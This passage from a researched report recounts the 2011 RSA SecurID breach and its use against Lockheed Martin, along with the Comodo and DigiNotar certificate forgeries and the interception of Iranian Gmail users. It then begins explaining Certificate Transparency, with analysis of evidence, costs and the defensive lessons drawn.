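Currie suggested storing the backups in bank deposit boxes, or having customers pay an independent firm to keep them. Clive Robinson, another regular reader, objected that more storage places would give attackers more targets, and that a trip to the bank takes a day, or longer if the customer's server fails before a holiday weekend. These are real drawbacks, but a day's wait is reasonable for a customer who has lost both the server and the CD.

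RSA had good reason to keep backups of the seeds, but not on the server that delivered new ones, which needed a connection every 15 minutes. RSA needed the old seeds only on the rare occasions when a customer lost its data, so it could have kept them on disks in a safe. Storing them on the delivery server made recovery easier but left every customer continually exposed.

### What the intruders could do with the data

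RSA has never published a full description of what it lost. Coviello told Congress only that the attackers had extracted "certain information" related to SecurID. According to Boston University's slides, outsiders guessed in 2011 that the attackers had taken the seeds, the source code or a master key from which RSA generated seeds. The source code alone would have been of limited use, for the reason given above. A master key would have been worse than the seeds, because the attackers might also have used it to generate seeds for tokens that RSA had yet to make, including any replacements. Leetham's account suggests that the intruders took the seeds, but it remains uncertain whether they could read them.

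Some RSA staff told WIRED that the warehouse stored the seeds in encrypted form and that the intruders still needed the key. But Leetham says RSA encrypted the seeds for delivery after fetching them from the warehouse, which suggests they were stored unencrypted, though RSA could have encrypted them twice. Coviello, Curry, Duane and the sales executive David Castignola all say nobody ever confirmed the theft of a complete, readable list.

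Curry says in Malicious Life that only half of the data left the network, and that the intruders attacked again five weeks later but failed because much of the network was still shut down. RSA first assumed they had come back for the other half. In October 2011 it found evidence that they had probably been looking for the decryption key, and inferred that they had never had it. Curry now calls the breach "probably a non-event."

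There are reasons to doubt this inference. By Curry's account, two groups were in the network, and the one that came back in April may not have been the one that had the file. Leetham, who worked from the logs, thought he was looking at the full database, not half of it. RSA also kept its new conclusion private, so nobody outside the company could examine the evidence. Curry says it wanted to avoid another round of news coverage. On 4 October, around the time RSA reached that conclusion, Coviello testified that he knew of one case in which stolen information had reportedly played a part in an attack on another organization. That organization was RSA's customer Lockheed Martin, whose investigators are convinced, on evidence covered in the next section, that the thieves could compute working codes.

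It is also unclear whether the intruders got the records that link seeds to customers. The former executives think a thief would have serious difficulty using the seeds without those records, and Duane cut network connections partly to protect the records.

But a thief who can watch his target log in doesn't need the records. Suppose he has 40 million readable seeds with their serial numbers, and malware on an engineer's PC records the code 482913 at 9:14. He computes the 9:14 code for every seed. Since there are a million possible codes, the right seed will match, and so will about 40 wrong ones. When the engineer logs in again an hour later, the thief checks the matching seeds against the new code. The chance that any wrong seed matches again is about one in 25,000. Drifting clocks add some candidates, which a third code would eliminate. The missing records would therefore have protected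 most SecurID users from a thief who knew nothing else about them, but not users whose computers he had already infected.

### Shutting down and replacing the tokens

On the night the security team learned that the intruders had stolen the contents of the seed warehouse, Duane and an IT manager went into RSA's data center and pulled out network cables one by one, disconnecting the factory, the customer order systems and the company's website. "I basically shut off RSA's business," Duane told WIRED. According to Malicious Life, an employee had halted production a few days earlier after noticing a suspicious data transfer.

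Staff then wiped every machine the intruders had used, and some next to them, whether or not anyone had saved the data. The FBI ran background checks on employees because the intruders seemed to know RSA's systems so well. RSA announced the theft on 17 March, and about 90 people began telephoning customers. Curry says that within a week some 1,200 of RSA's 2,400 employees had dropped their normal work for the response. The callers advised customers to add a PIN to their logins or lengthen the one they had. This was sensible because the PIN was the one part of the login that the thieves couldn't have taken from RSA, but it also meant relying on the factor that SecurID was supposed to back up.

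The only complete remedy was to give every user a new token with a new seed. Joe Tucci, EMC's chief executive, proposed early on to replace all 40 million or more tokens. RSA had far fewer in stock and had just halted production. When the factory restarted, it ran below normal capacity for weeks.

RSA therefore had to ration its help. On EMC's July results call (*Q2 FY2011 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2011), finance chief David Goulden said that RSA had at first recommended full replacement only to defense firms and related government agencies, which it believed were the likely targets. In June, after the news about Lockheed Martin, it offered replacements to every customer that used SecurID to protect corporate networks. These were most of its customers, but they had only about a third of the tokens, some 13 million. The rest belonged to a small number of firms, such as banks, that gave tokens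 to consumers. RSA offered to monitor transactions for these firms to detect fraud. Goulden argued that the stolen information was less useful against individual consumers and that the attackers probably weren't after money.

EMC recorded a charge of $66 million for the wider program in the second quarter of 2011, and this is the figure usually given for the cost of the breach. Goulden had described it as a provision for the replacements and monitoring that customers might ask for, although *RSA SecurID Breach Cost $66 Million* (Schwartz, 2011) reported that EMC had spent the money between April and June. EMC turned out to have set aside too much. Its outlook for 2012, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *EMC*, includes the release of an excess reserve equal to about 0.1 percent of an expected $22 billion in revenue, or very roughly $20 million. However, the $66 million leaves out what EMC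 spent in the first quarter on the investigation, stronger defenses and its first help to customers, which it counted in its ordinary results.

EMC could easily afford the cost. The company's filed results for the quarter, EMC (2011), put the effect on the year's net income at $56 million, or two cents a share. RSA's revenue rose by 13.5 percent in 2011 to $828 million, according to EMC's annual report, after growing 20 percent the year before. The report attributes the rise in product sales mainly to other RSA products, so this growth doesn't show that SecurID was unharmed. However, Goulden said that SecurID sales had grown in the second quarter.

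None of these figures include what customers spent collecting old tokens, handing out new ones and helping employees who couldn't log in. The US Department of Defense had to replace every RSA token it used, the NSA's director told a Senate committee the following year.

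## Stolen SecurID data and the attack on Lockheed Martin

Lockheed Martin, the largest US defense contractor, found intruders in its network on 21 May 2011, about two months after RSA announced the theft. The intruders were logging in with valid SecurID codes. Within two weeks, RSA confirmed that they had used information stolen from RSA. It confirmed no other such case that year. RSA's former executives now say that nobody proved the connection.

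### From a stolen seed to a working login

To log in with a stolen seed, a thief also needs the user's name and PIN, and has to know which of RSA's 40 million seeds is in that user's token.

An attacker with stolen SecurID seeds can get the other information needed to log in from one infected computer. According to Route Fifty's *RSA confirms its tokens used in Lockheed hack*, researchers believed that a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, had captured a Lockheed user's ID, PIN and several codes. This was a plausible theory. The recorded codes expire too quickly to be much use for logging in later, but an attacker can use them to identify the seed that produced them.

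As the earlier example of the engineer's PC showed, two observed codes are normally enough to pick out one seed from 40 million. Drifting clocks make the search harder, and a shorter list of seeds makes it easier. The numbers below are illustrative arithmetic and don't come from any investigation. Suppose the thief has N readable seeds, knows when the user typed each code, and accepts a match in any of w neighbouring minutes to allow for a drifting clock. If the codes of different tokens behave like random six-digit numbers, the average number of wrong seeds that still match after m observed codes is

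$$N \times \left(\frac{w}{10^6}\right)^m$$

| Seeds to search | Clock tolerance | Wrong matches after one code | Wrong matches after two codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | none (w = 1) | 40 | 0.00004 |
| 40 million | 1 minute either way (w = 3) | 120 | 0.0004 |
| 40 million | 10 minutes either way (w = 21) | 840 | 0.02 |
| 45,000 (one large customer) | none (w = 1) | 0.045 | practically zero |

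Even with very inaccurate clocks, a second code usually rules out every seed but the right one. A thief who also had the customer records, and so knew which 45,000 tokens had gone to one company, would usually need only one code (last row). Without the records, he has to wait for the user to log in again.

The most important assumption is that the seeds are readable. If they are encrypted and the thief lacks the key, he can't compute any codes to compare. An incomplete list is much less of an obstacle. With a random half of the seeds, he has a 50% chance of having any one employee's seed, and if he infects three employees' computers, he has a 7 in 8 chance of having at least one of their seeds.

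A keylogger also defeats the precautions customers were taking that spring. It records a long PIN as easily as a short one, and it would have captured the second password that Lockheed had reportedly begun asking for at remote logins.

### The intrusion at Lockheed

Steve Adegbite, Lockheed's director of cybersecurity, described the attack at a conference in February 2013. "We almost missed it," he said, according to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). The intruders had valid credentials, including a SecurID login, belonging to someone at one of Lockheed's business partners. Lockheed's staff first thought the user was a new person in the department. Then they saw that the user was collecting data in stages, and that the data was unrelated to the account holder's work.

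This is hard to reconcile with the company's first public statement, on 28 May, that its security team had detected the attack "almost immediately" (Lockheed Martin, 2011). Both could be true if the team reacted quickly once the alarms went off, but neither account gives the date of the first fraudulent login. Either way, the intruders passed every check in the login system and were detected by their behaviour afterwards.

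Adegbite credited the company's "Cyber Kill Chain," a method of dividing an attack into seven steps, from reconnaissance to removing the data, and trying to block the intruder at each. One part of it denies data even to a properly logged-in user who has no valid reason to see it. This is a sensible defense against forged logins because it can still protect the data after a forged login is accepted. The Kill Chain was a multimillion-dollar investment, which Adegbite thought worthwhile only for companies likely to face this kind of attacker.

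Lockheed has always maintained that it lost nothing important, though its wording has varied. In the 2011 statement, it said that no customer, program or employee personal data had been compromised. Cutter and Baldor (2011), in *Lockheed attack highlights rise in cyber espionage*, reported that Lockheed and the Department of Homeland Security both insisted the attack had been stopped before anyone stole critical data. By 2013 Adegbite was making the stronger claim that "no information was lost," while presenting the system he credited with that result. No outside investigator has published findings that confirm any of these versions.

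Lockheed Martin shut off remote access that weekend and told people who worked from home to come into an office for at least a week. According to Dark Reading's *Lockheed Martin Suffers Massive Cyberattack*, it also promised new tokens to all remote workers and told all 133,000 employees to reset their network passwords. The company-wide reset suggests that Lockheed was not sure the intruders had only one person's password.

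Published counts of the replaced tokens differ. The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor* gives 45,000, for employees who logged in from home or hotels. Silicon UK reported a technology blogger's estimate that 100,000 staff would need new tokens. The lower number is more believable because it refers to a specific group of users, and the higher one looks like the number of people who had to change their passwords.

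### L-3 and Northrop Grumman

News reports soon added two more defense contractors to the list of victims, on much thinner evidence.

The evidence for the L-3 case is a leaked e-mail. On 6 April, less than three weeks after RSA's announcement, an executive in L-3 Communications' Stratus Group told the group's 5,000 workers that the company had been "actively targeted with penetration attacks leveraging the compromised information." WIRED's 2011 report on the message, reproduced by OODA Loop, noted that it didn't make clear whether the attackers had got in or how L-3 knew that SecurID was involved. A spokeswoman said only that the company had "gotten to the bottom of the issue." eWeek's headline, *Northrop Grumman, L-3 Communications Hacked via Cloned RSA SecurID Tokens*, therefore goes well beyond what is known, and the article itself acknowledges that the e-mail doesn't establish whether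 anyone broke in.

If L-3 was right about the cause, someone was trying to use the stolen data more than six weeks before Lockheed noticed its intruders. RSA's parent company later said that RSA had advised defense firms from the start to replace their tokens, but Lockheed was still using old ones in late May. The shortage of new tokens may explain that, but neither RSA nor Lockheed has said so.

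Even less is known about Northrop Grumman. Fox News' *Northrop Grumman May Have Been Hit by Cyberattack, Source Says* quoted an unnamed employee who said the company had shut down remote access without warning on 26 May, surprising even senior managers, and had reset passwords across the organization. The company could have been responding to a break-in or taking precautions after hearing about the attack on Lockheed five days earlier. In his 6 June letter to customers, Coviello called the Lockheed attack the only confirmed use of the stolen information.

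### Did the intruders use RSA's seeds?

In June 2011, Lockheed said that it had proof the hackers had used data stolen from RSA, and RSA officials said they accepted its findings (Drew, 2011, *Stolen Data Is Tracked to Hacking at Lockheed*). ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) quotes a letter from Coviello stating that RSA was "able to confirm" the connection on 2 June. Four months later, he told Congress only that stolen information had reportedly played a part in one attack. In 2021, he told WIRED that he didn't think the Lockheed attack was related to RSA at all.

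Most of the other former RSA employees who spoke to WIRED also said that nobody had ever proved the link. They argue that nobody confirmed the theft of a full, readable list of seeds, or of the customer records. But the thieves could have carried out the attack without the customer records, and attacking one account takes only one seed, not all 40 million. The objection matters only if the stolen seeds were encrypted or corrupted, and RSA has never published its evidence that the thieves lacked the decryption key.

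A source familiar with Lockheed Martin's investigation told WIRED that the company had watched the hackers enter SecurID codes in real time and had checked that the targeted users still had their tokens. Lockheed then replaced those tokens, and the hackers kept entering codes from the old ones, which no longer worked.

Valid codes alone are weak evidence that an intruder had the seeds. An intruder with a keylogger can read a code as the user types it and try to use it first, within the same minute, without any seeds. The users still had their tokens, which rules out a stolen token but not a keylogger.

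The codes from old tokens are harder to explain without the seeds. Once an employee switched to a new token, a keylogger would have captured its codes, so intruders who were only copying keystrokes would have entered those. Intruders who kept entering codes from a token that nobody used any more were probably computing them. They could instead have been trying codes recorded weeks earlier, but they had already logged in successfully and would have known that such codes had expired. Lockheed could have checked by calculating what the old token would have shown at the minute of each attempt. A match would have meant that the intruders had the seed. WIRED doesn't report whether Lockheed made this comparison, and the company hasn't published its logs.

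Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the seed came from RSA. Lockheed's own login server had to hold a copy of every seed it used, so an intruder who broke into it could have computed the same codes. Lockheed's investigators were in a good position to check for this, and they blamed RSA. The timing also supports their explanation, but outsiders can't verify it independently.

Keith Alexander, who led both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written testimony in March 2012 that the RSA breach had enabled "actors wielding counterfeit credentials" to attack at least one American defense contractor (Alexander, 2012, *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander*). The word "counterfeit" fits codes computed from a stolen seed better than it fits a borrowed password. He also referred to breaches at "some" users outside the Defense Department, which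 suggests that he knew of more than one victim, though he named none.

His position gave him access to intelligence that neither company had, and he offered the senators more detail in closed session. But his technical language was careless. In writing he referred to a compromised algorithm and "stolen certificates," and the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Cyber Command* (2012) shows that he told his questioners the thieves had taken "certifications and underlying software." A SecurID fob computes its codes from a seed and needs no certificate, and the algorithm was already public. His testimony is therefore decent evidence that the US government blamed the RSA breach for attacks on contractors, but much weaker evidence of how the intruders got in. He may also have been relying partly on what Lockheed and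 RSA had told the government.

RSA's 2011 admission may count for more than the denials of executives who now reject the link. RSA had strong commercial reasons to dispute Lockheed's findings, and accepting them led to an expensive replacement program. The executives haven't said what was wrong with the confirmation that Coviello announced. The intruders at Lockheed were probably computing codes from stolen seeds, and RSA is the most plausible source of those seeds. "Never proven" is still a fair description of the public record, since the logs that might prove the link are private.

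### Replacing the tokens

In June 2011 RSA had to act as though the stolen seeds were in use, whatever its executives came to think later. Its letter offered new tokens to customers "with concentrated user bases," typically those protecting intellectual property and corporate networks. Coviello told *The Wall Street Journal* that RSA was ready to replace the tokens of "virtually every customer we have," according to eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*. The two statements differ less than they seem to, because the firms described in the letter were most of RSA's customers, though they had only a minority of the tokens.

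The analyst Avivah Litan put the potential cost of the tokens at about $1.30 each, according to eWeek. At that price, all 40 million would cost about $52 million, and Lockheed's 45,000 would cost less than $60,000. A company like Lockheed must have spent far more than that on bringing remote workers back to their offices and getting each of them a new token over several weeks.

Some customers wanted to leave RSA. One supplier told eWeek that four had called in a single morning to ask for alternatives, including a firm that worked with the Defense Department. He planned to move customers to Cryptocard, a smaller competitor whose product gave them more control over how the codes were generated. If a customer creates its own seeds and the manufacturer never sees them, a break-in at the manufacturer can't expose them. The customer then has to protect and back up the seeds itself, work that many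 of RSA's customers had been glad to leave to RSA.

The Defense Department stayed with RSA, but according to Alexander, Cyber Command warned the networks at risk and then directed the replacement of every RSA token in the department. He told the senators that RSA had supplied the replacements in order of priority. By March 2012, he wrote, the department had seen no intrusions into its own networks related to the RSA breach, "partly as a result of our actions." New seeds would certainly have made the stolen ones useless on those networks. But before the new tokens arrived, an intruder on a military network might have gone unnoticed, since Lockheed's intruders looked like a new colleague until they began collecting the wrong files.

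## The DigiNotar break-in and its forged certificates

In the week that RSA announced its theft, an intruder obtained nine forged certificates from Comodo, a much larger certificate authority than DigiNotar. According to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), he broke into a reseller's account, created a new user name for himself and ordered certificates for sites including Gmail, Yahoo, Skype and Firefox's add-ons page. He needed access only to the ordering system, and Comodo's signing keys stayed in their hardware security modules (HSMs).

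An internal check at Comodo caught the orders almost immediately, and Comodo revoked all nine certificates. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) explains that Mozilla also hard-coded a block on their serial numbers in a Firefox update released a week after the break-in. Mozilla had few other options because the reseller's certificates were issued directly from one of Comodo's roots, with no separate intermediate, so blocking the reseller would also have blocked many legitimate websites.

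Comodo knew which certificates the intruder had ordered, so a short list of serial numbers was enough to block them. Nobody at DigiNotar could draw up a complete list that summer, which largely explains why the company, unlike Comodo, did not survive.

The same person may have broken into both Comodo and DigiNotar. The DigiNotar intruder left a message in a script containing the phrase "Janam Fadaye Rahbar", roughly "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader" in Persian, which had also appeared after the Comodo attack. The phrase had been public since March, so an imitator could have copied it. A footnote to Fox-IT's final report on DigiNotar provides better evidence. Someone calling himself ComodoHacker published a program signed with the forged Google certificate, so he either had that certificate's private key or knew someone who did.

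It is unclear whether the hacker worked alone. Comodo traced the attack against it mainly to an address in Tehran. It noted that the intruder targeted communication sites, not banks, and could use the certificates only with control of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and it concluded that a state was probably responsible. In an e-mail quoted in Deutsche Welle's *Compromised connections*, the self-described Comodohacker insisted that he had acted alone, but the broadcaster couldn't verify where he was or whether he had carried out the attack.

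### From the web server to the signing software

Dutch notaries founded DigiNotar in 1998, and by 2011 it belonged to the American firm VASCO. It ran dozens of certificate authorities on eight servers. Some issued certificates for ordinary websites, while others served the Dutch government, the Dutch bar association, card payments in shops and a taxi-driver registration project. Some certificates let people sign documents with the legal force of a handwritten signature. DigiNotar's customers were mostly Dutch, but browsers around the world trusted its root certificate, so it could issue a certificate for google.com that those browsers would accept.

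On 30 August, DigiNotar hired the Dutch security company Fox-IT to investigate. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), Fox-IT's final report, is the fullest account. Fox-IT found that the intruder had entered on 17 June through two web servers running an outdated version of the website program DotNetNuke, which had publicly known flaws. He put scripts on the servers for moving files in and out. One server also had a configuration file containing the user name and password for a database in DigiNotar's office network, and the firewall allowed the server to connect to that database. He was using the database machine the same day.

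DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, with a firewall controlling traffic between them. The certificate authority servers were in the innermost segment, and in a room that staff could enter only through interlocking doors, with a hand scan and a PIN. But many of the firewall's 156 rules made exceptions for traffic between segments.

The intruder used these exceptions to build tunnels. Firewall rules generally depend on which machine starts a connection and which port it uses. A program on an inside machine could therefore connect outward to one of the hacked web servers on port 443, the port for encrypted web pages, and the firewall let it through. Another program linked a web server to the intruder's machine. Through such links he could run a remote-desktop session inward, which let him see the screen and use the keyboard and mouse of a computer with no direct internet connection.

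By the early hours of 1 July, the intruder was scanning the innermost segment from a workstation inside it. Fox-IT didn't examine that workstation, so it is still unclear how he got into the segment. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, notes that all the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator password gave access to all of them. That password was weak enough to guess by brute force. The servers Fox-IT investigated had no antivirus software, and they contained well-known hacking tools that such software normally detects.

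DigiNotar could in principle have seen much of this as it happened. The firewall logged the tunnels, with more than 120,000 entries for one of them on 1 July alone, but it logged up to two million entries a day in total. The intrusion prevention system stood outside the firewall, where it raised many false alarms. After the scandal broke, F-Secure also found pages on DigiNotar's public website that other hackers had left there, one of them in May 2009. These pages probably had nothing to do with the 2011 attack, but DigiNotar hadn't removed them.

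### An HSM that signed for the intruder

The intruder still had to learn how to issue a certificate. His first attempts, on the evening of 2 July, failed. He worked mostly at night and at weekends, and crashed the signing software at least once. Between 7 and 9 July he seems to have practised by reissuing certificates from old customer requests. On Sunday 10 July he succeeded with a certificate for *.google.com, where the asterisk stands for any subdomain. By midnight he had issued 283 certificates.

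The intruder could obtain signatures without copying a signing key. DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module (HSM) connected to the network. To activate a key, an authorized employee put a smartcard into the HSM and typed a PIN. The certificate software could then send requests to the HSM and receive signatures automatically. Two employees had to approve each customer's order, but they did so in a separate administrative program, before the request reached the signing software. The intruder submitted his requests after that step, so they did not need approval.

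The remaining protection was to leave keys inactive when nobody needed them. DigiNotar had no records of when employees inserted or removed the smartcards, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues looked for indirect evidence that the keys had been active. An authority has to sign its lists of revoked certificates with its own key, so the key must have been active whenever the software produced a list automatically. The logs on six of the eight servers contained such lists.

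One of the keys in use belonged to DigiNotar's root. A root key is rarely needed, so an authority can keep it disconnected except for the occasional signature, but DigiNotar's was available to software on a networked server. Fox-IT was willing to clear only the authorities for shop payments, because DigiNotar said their smartcard had been in a vault throughout. It didn't clear the taxi project, even though there were no automatically generated lists, because an employee might have activated the project's key for legitimate work while the intruder was waiting.

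There is no evidence that any key left the HSM, so the device probably worked as its makers promised. The intruder still obtained signatures, as happened at Adobe a year later, but Adobe had records of the misuse. DigiNotar's HSM kept its logs only briefly and erased them whenever someone switched it off, which had already happened before Fox-IT arrived. The manufacturer recommended sending the logs to a separate server, but DigiNotar hadn't done so and lost the one record that the intruder might have been unable to tamper with.

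### Why nobody could list the forged certificates

DigiNotar discovered the forgeries itself. A daily test compared issued certificates with the company's customer records, but the test had stopped working. When staff got it running again on 19 July, it found certificates with no matching order. A working test would probably have exposed the first batch on 11 July.

According to Prins, DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates at once, another 129 on 21 July and 75 more on 27 July, 332 in all. It then thought the problem was under control and told neither its customers nor the authorities.

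Fox-IT later counted 531 forged certificates in the logs of two servers. It found 332 of them in DigiNotar's databases, the same number that DigiNotar had revoked in July. An Iranian user published one more, the Google certificate, at the end of August. The other 198 are known only from log entries, which give the name on each certificate but not the serial number that a certificate authority needs to revoke it. DigiNotar's July clean-up had therefore removed every forgery it could find but missed about 200, including the most important, the Google certificate.

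There may have been many more than 531 forged certificates. Fox-IT picked out the forgeries by their conspicuous names, such as www.cia.gov or "VeriSign Root CA", so one for an ordinary Dutch company would not have stood out. The logs were also stored on servers the intruder controlled, where he had deleted or altered database records. On the server that issued government certificates, somebody had switched logging off for eight hours on the night of 2 July. Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe how he could have hidden everything by copying the database and logs, issuing certificates and then restoring the copies.

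The investigators tried to check the logs against another file, in which the software apparently stored the serial number of every certificate it issued. They found 236 numbers in this file that matched no known certificate. Of these, 203 were on the server that also had the 198 log lines without certificates, so most of them probably belong to those forgeries. The other 33, including two on the government server, are more worrying because they come from three servers whose logs showed no forged certificates. Fox-IT acknowledged that software errors or abandoned requests may have left these 33 numbers, but it couldn't establish this for all of them.

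A browser may check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid, using the certificate's serial number. DigiNotar had followed the standard practice of answering "good" for any number it hadn't revoked, including numbers it had no record of. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, it began answering "revoked" for every number missing from its customer records, so that forged certificates would be reported as revoked even if no one had identified them.

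It couldn't deal with duplicate serial numbers. The software could apparently issue a new certificate with the same serial number and dates as an existing one, but with a different key. DigiNotar's staff had reused a serial number themselves on 29 August. Their records didn't contain the Google certificate, so they created another certificate with the same serial number to revoke that number. The intruder could have copied the number of a genuine certificate in the same way. A browser checking his copy would then have received the response "good", because the genuine certificate was good.

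This made even DigiNotar's older certificates suspect, since the intruder could backdate a forgery to a time before the break-in. Browser makers also couldn't rely on the improved answers, because some programs never request them and an attacker who controls a victim's connection can block the request. Blocking serial numbers had worked for Comodo's nine forged certificates, but the only safe remedy for DigiNotar was to stop trusting the company. Browser makers began removing its root certificate at the end of August, and most of the others followed after the Dutch government withdrew its own trust on 3 September.

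### The interception in Iran

The Google certificate was the intruder's only known large-scale success. On 30 July, somebody tested it three times within an hour from an Iranian address that had also connected to DigiNotar's hacked web server, which is good evidence linking the break-in to the certificate's later use. (The final report's timeline puts the first test on 27 July.) The intruder also forgot to use his usual relay for five seconds on 24 July, revealing another address, which belonged to an Iranian broadband customer.

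Large numbers of people in Iran began to receive the certificate on 4 August. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the interception probably worked like this:

1. Someone types the address of Gmail, and the computer asks a DNS server where to find it.
2. The DNS server gives the location of the attacker's machine instead of Google's.
3. The attacker's machine presents the forged certificate, which passes the browser's usual checks. The browser may also ask DigiNotar about revocation, and DigiNotar answers "good".
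4. The page loads with no warning, and the user logs in.

The attacker could capture a password by reading the traffic as he passed it on to Google, or by showing an imitation of the login page. He could also steal the login cookie, the small file that keeps a user signed in, and use it to open the mailbox. From there he could reset passwords at Facebook or Twitter. Revoking the certificate did not invalidate stolen passwords and cookies, so Prins advised every user in Iran to log out and in again, or preferably to change passwords.

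The second step is the least certain. Fox-IT thinks the attacker had "poisoned" DNS servers, which means flooding them with false answers until they stored one and passed it on to users. Stored answers expire after a set time, which would explain why requests about the certificate rose to sharp peaks and then suddenly dropped. Poisoning would also explain why the interception affected some people using encrypted connections through other countries, since their computers might still have used a local DNS server. Equipment that intercepted traffic inside Iran shouldn't have affected those connections.

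But someone running a large Iranian DNS server could have produced similar peaks by switching the false answer on and off. Hoogstraaten and colleagues say they couldn't determine the method without detailed knowledge of Iran's networks. The victims used many different internet providers. This fits a government operation but doesn't prove one, because poisoning doesn't require the provider's cooperation.

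The interception ended because Google had built into its Chrome browser a list of the keys it accepted for Google's own sites. The forged certificate passed Chrome's normal checks but failed the comparison with this list. On 28 August a user in Iran asked about the resulting warning on a Google help forum. The German government's computer emergency team told its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening. Tehran Bureau's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011) credits that user with the discovery. Other Chrome users had presumably seen the same warning since early August and clicked away or given up.

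Chrome's list protected only people who used Chrome. One reader who commented on Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) reported getting no alert from Google Talk, the company's own chat program. Another pointed out that Google didn't offer its two-step login in Iran.

DigiNotar could have noticed the forged Google certificate earlier by looking at its own records. Browsers sent it more than 650,000 requests to check the certificate, or around 25,000 a day from 4 August. These were very roughly a tenth of all the requests it received, and the certificate's serial number didn't appear in its customer records. On 28 July, its staff had discovered that someone in Iran had checked a forged Yahoo certificate. The final report recommends that certificate authorities watch for requests about unknown serial numbers.

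### How many people were affected

The usual figure of 300,000 Iranian victims comes from those same requests. Before the revocation, DigiNotar received requests to check the Google certificate from 298,140 different internet addresses, and replied to all of them that the certificate was good.

Reports differ on how many of the addresses were Iranian. The final report's summary gives 95 percent, but its detailed chapter applies that figure to requests from Iran (634,665 of 665,974). The same chapter gives about 6,000 addresses outside Iran, which would make 98 percent of the addresses Iranian. Prins had earlier said more than 99 percent. The differences hardly matter, because the foreign addresses in the sample that Fox-IT inspected mainly belonged to relays that people use to get around censorship, and many of their users were probably Iranians too. Google didn't depend on DigiNotar's logs,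 and its security manager Heather Adkins also said that those affected were "primarily located in Iran" (AFP, 2011).

The number of victims is harder to estimate than the number of addresses. A family or an office may share one address, so several victims may appear in the logs as one. A person whose provider assigns a new address every day may appear many times. Internet Explorer 6, an old browser, didn't check whether certificates had been revoked, so its users are missing from the count. A request shows only that a browser received the forged certificate. Some users then closed the page, while others logged in and lost their passwords. "Hundreds of thousands" fairly describes the scale, but the six-digit figure is less precise than it looks.

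An attacker can also block these requests. Comodo had seen only two suspicious ones for its nine certificates, and took this as a sign that nobody had used the certificates. Mozilla agreed but warned that an attacker might have blocked the requests. Most browsers at the time loaded the site anyway if they received no response. The attacker in Iran evidently did not block the requests, so people could count his victims.

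For the same reason, the logs can't show that he used only one certificate. DigiNotar also received 545 requests about eight other unknown serial numbers between July and the end of August. These could have been tests or interceptions aimed at a few people. A targeted interception might be more dangerous than the mass attack for a dissident pursued by a government, and it would leave almost no trace in the statistics.

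### The Dutch state and the end of DigiNotar

DigiNotar's collapse was also a crisis for the Dutch government. The tax administration and the government's services for citizen login, vehicle registration and property registration relied on DigiNotar certificates. These certificates were part of PKIoverheid, a system under the state's own root, and DigiNotar was one of its several suppliers.

On 30 August DigiNotar still insisted that its government certificates were safe. Three days later Fox-IT found that the intruder had been on the server that issued them. The interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, then announced that the certificates were compromised, according to the ABC story relayed in *Dutch government websites safety not guaranteed* (2011). This went slightly beyond the evidence, since Prins reported no proof that any government certificate had been forged, only the two unexplained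 serial numbers. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) explains that the government switched to other suppliers because nobody could rule out forgeries. That was reason enough, because any proof would have had to come from logs that the intruder could edit.

On 3 September the government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and a director acting for the state took operational control of the company. The government didn't revoke its certificates that day because the services that used them might have stopped working before anyone could install replacements. Some of the systems involved exchanged data automatically, with nobody watching a screen. The certificates therefore remained formally valid for more than three weeks while government agencies replaced them, even though the government had called them unreliable.

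On 14 September the Dutch telecommunications regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as a supplier of legally binding signatures. The company filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a court in Haarlem declared it bankrupt the next day. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* attributes the collapse to the state's withdrawal of trust, but browser makers had already begun to reject DigiNotar's certificates, which left them worth very little to websites. RSA could send its customers new tokens and keep most of its business, but DigiNotar had no replacement to offer because its customers needed certificates from a firm that browsers still trusted.

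DigiNotar's signing keys had to be kept after the company went bankrupt on 20 September. Its government and legal-signature certificates were revoked eight days later, and most of the others on 1 November. Even then the tax administration kept using its certificates, with extra security measures, and accepted what it considered a minimal risk. During the earlier investigation, Fox-IT had to leave two systems unexamined because the tax administration couldn't do without them.

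In *Investigation Diginotar*, the Dutch Safety Board later examined how public bodies protected their digital communication with citizens. It faulted DigiNotar for negligence, and also the state for relying too much on trust in its supplier and too little on regular audits.

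## Web certificate safeguards after DigiNotar, and the eMudhra failure of 2026

The forged Google certificate existed for seven weeks before Google learned of it, and nobody ever compiled a complete list of the forged DigiNotar certificates. Browser makers spent the following years building safeguards against both problems. Those safeguards faced their hardest test in October 2026, when an outsider found that eight intermediate certificates from the Indian company eMudhra had private keys that anyone could guess.

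### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is a system of public, append-only logs of website certificates. DigiNotar was the main motive for it, as Cloudflare recounts. Google's engineers published the design in 2013. Chrome and Apple began requiring it for new certificates in 2018, and Firefox followed in 2025. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the certificate authority (CA) sends a draft of it, called a precertificate, to at least two logs.
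2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the finished certificate and signs it.
4. The browser checks that the timestamps come from logs it recognizes. If they are missing, it refuses to load the page.
5. Monitors, which are programs run by website owners or by companies working for them, download the new entries and look for names they know.

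The operator of a log must not be able to delete an embarrassing entry later. Each log therefore combines its entries into a tree of hashes. For a log with four certificates, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the top of the tree is

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\; H(h_3, h_4)\big)$$

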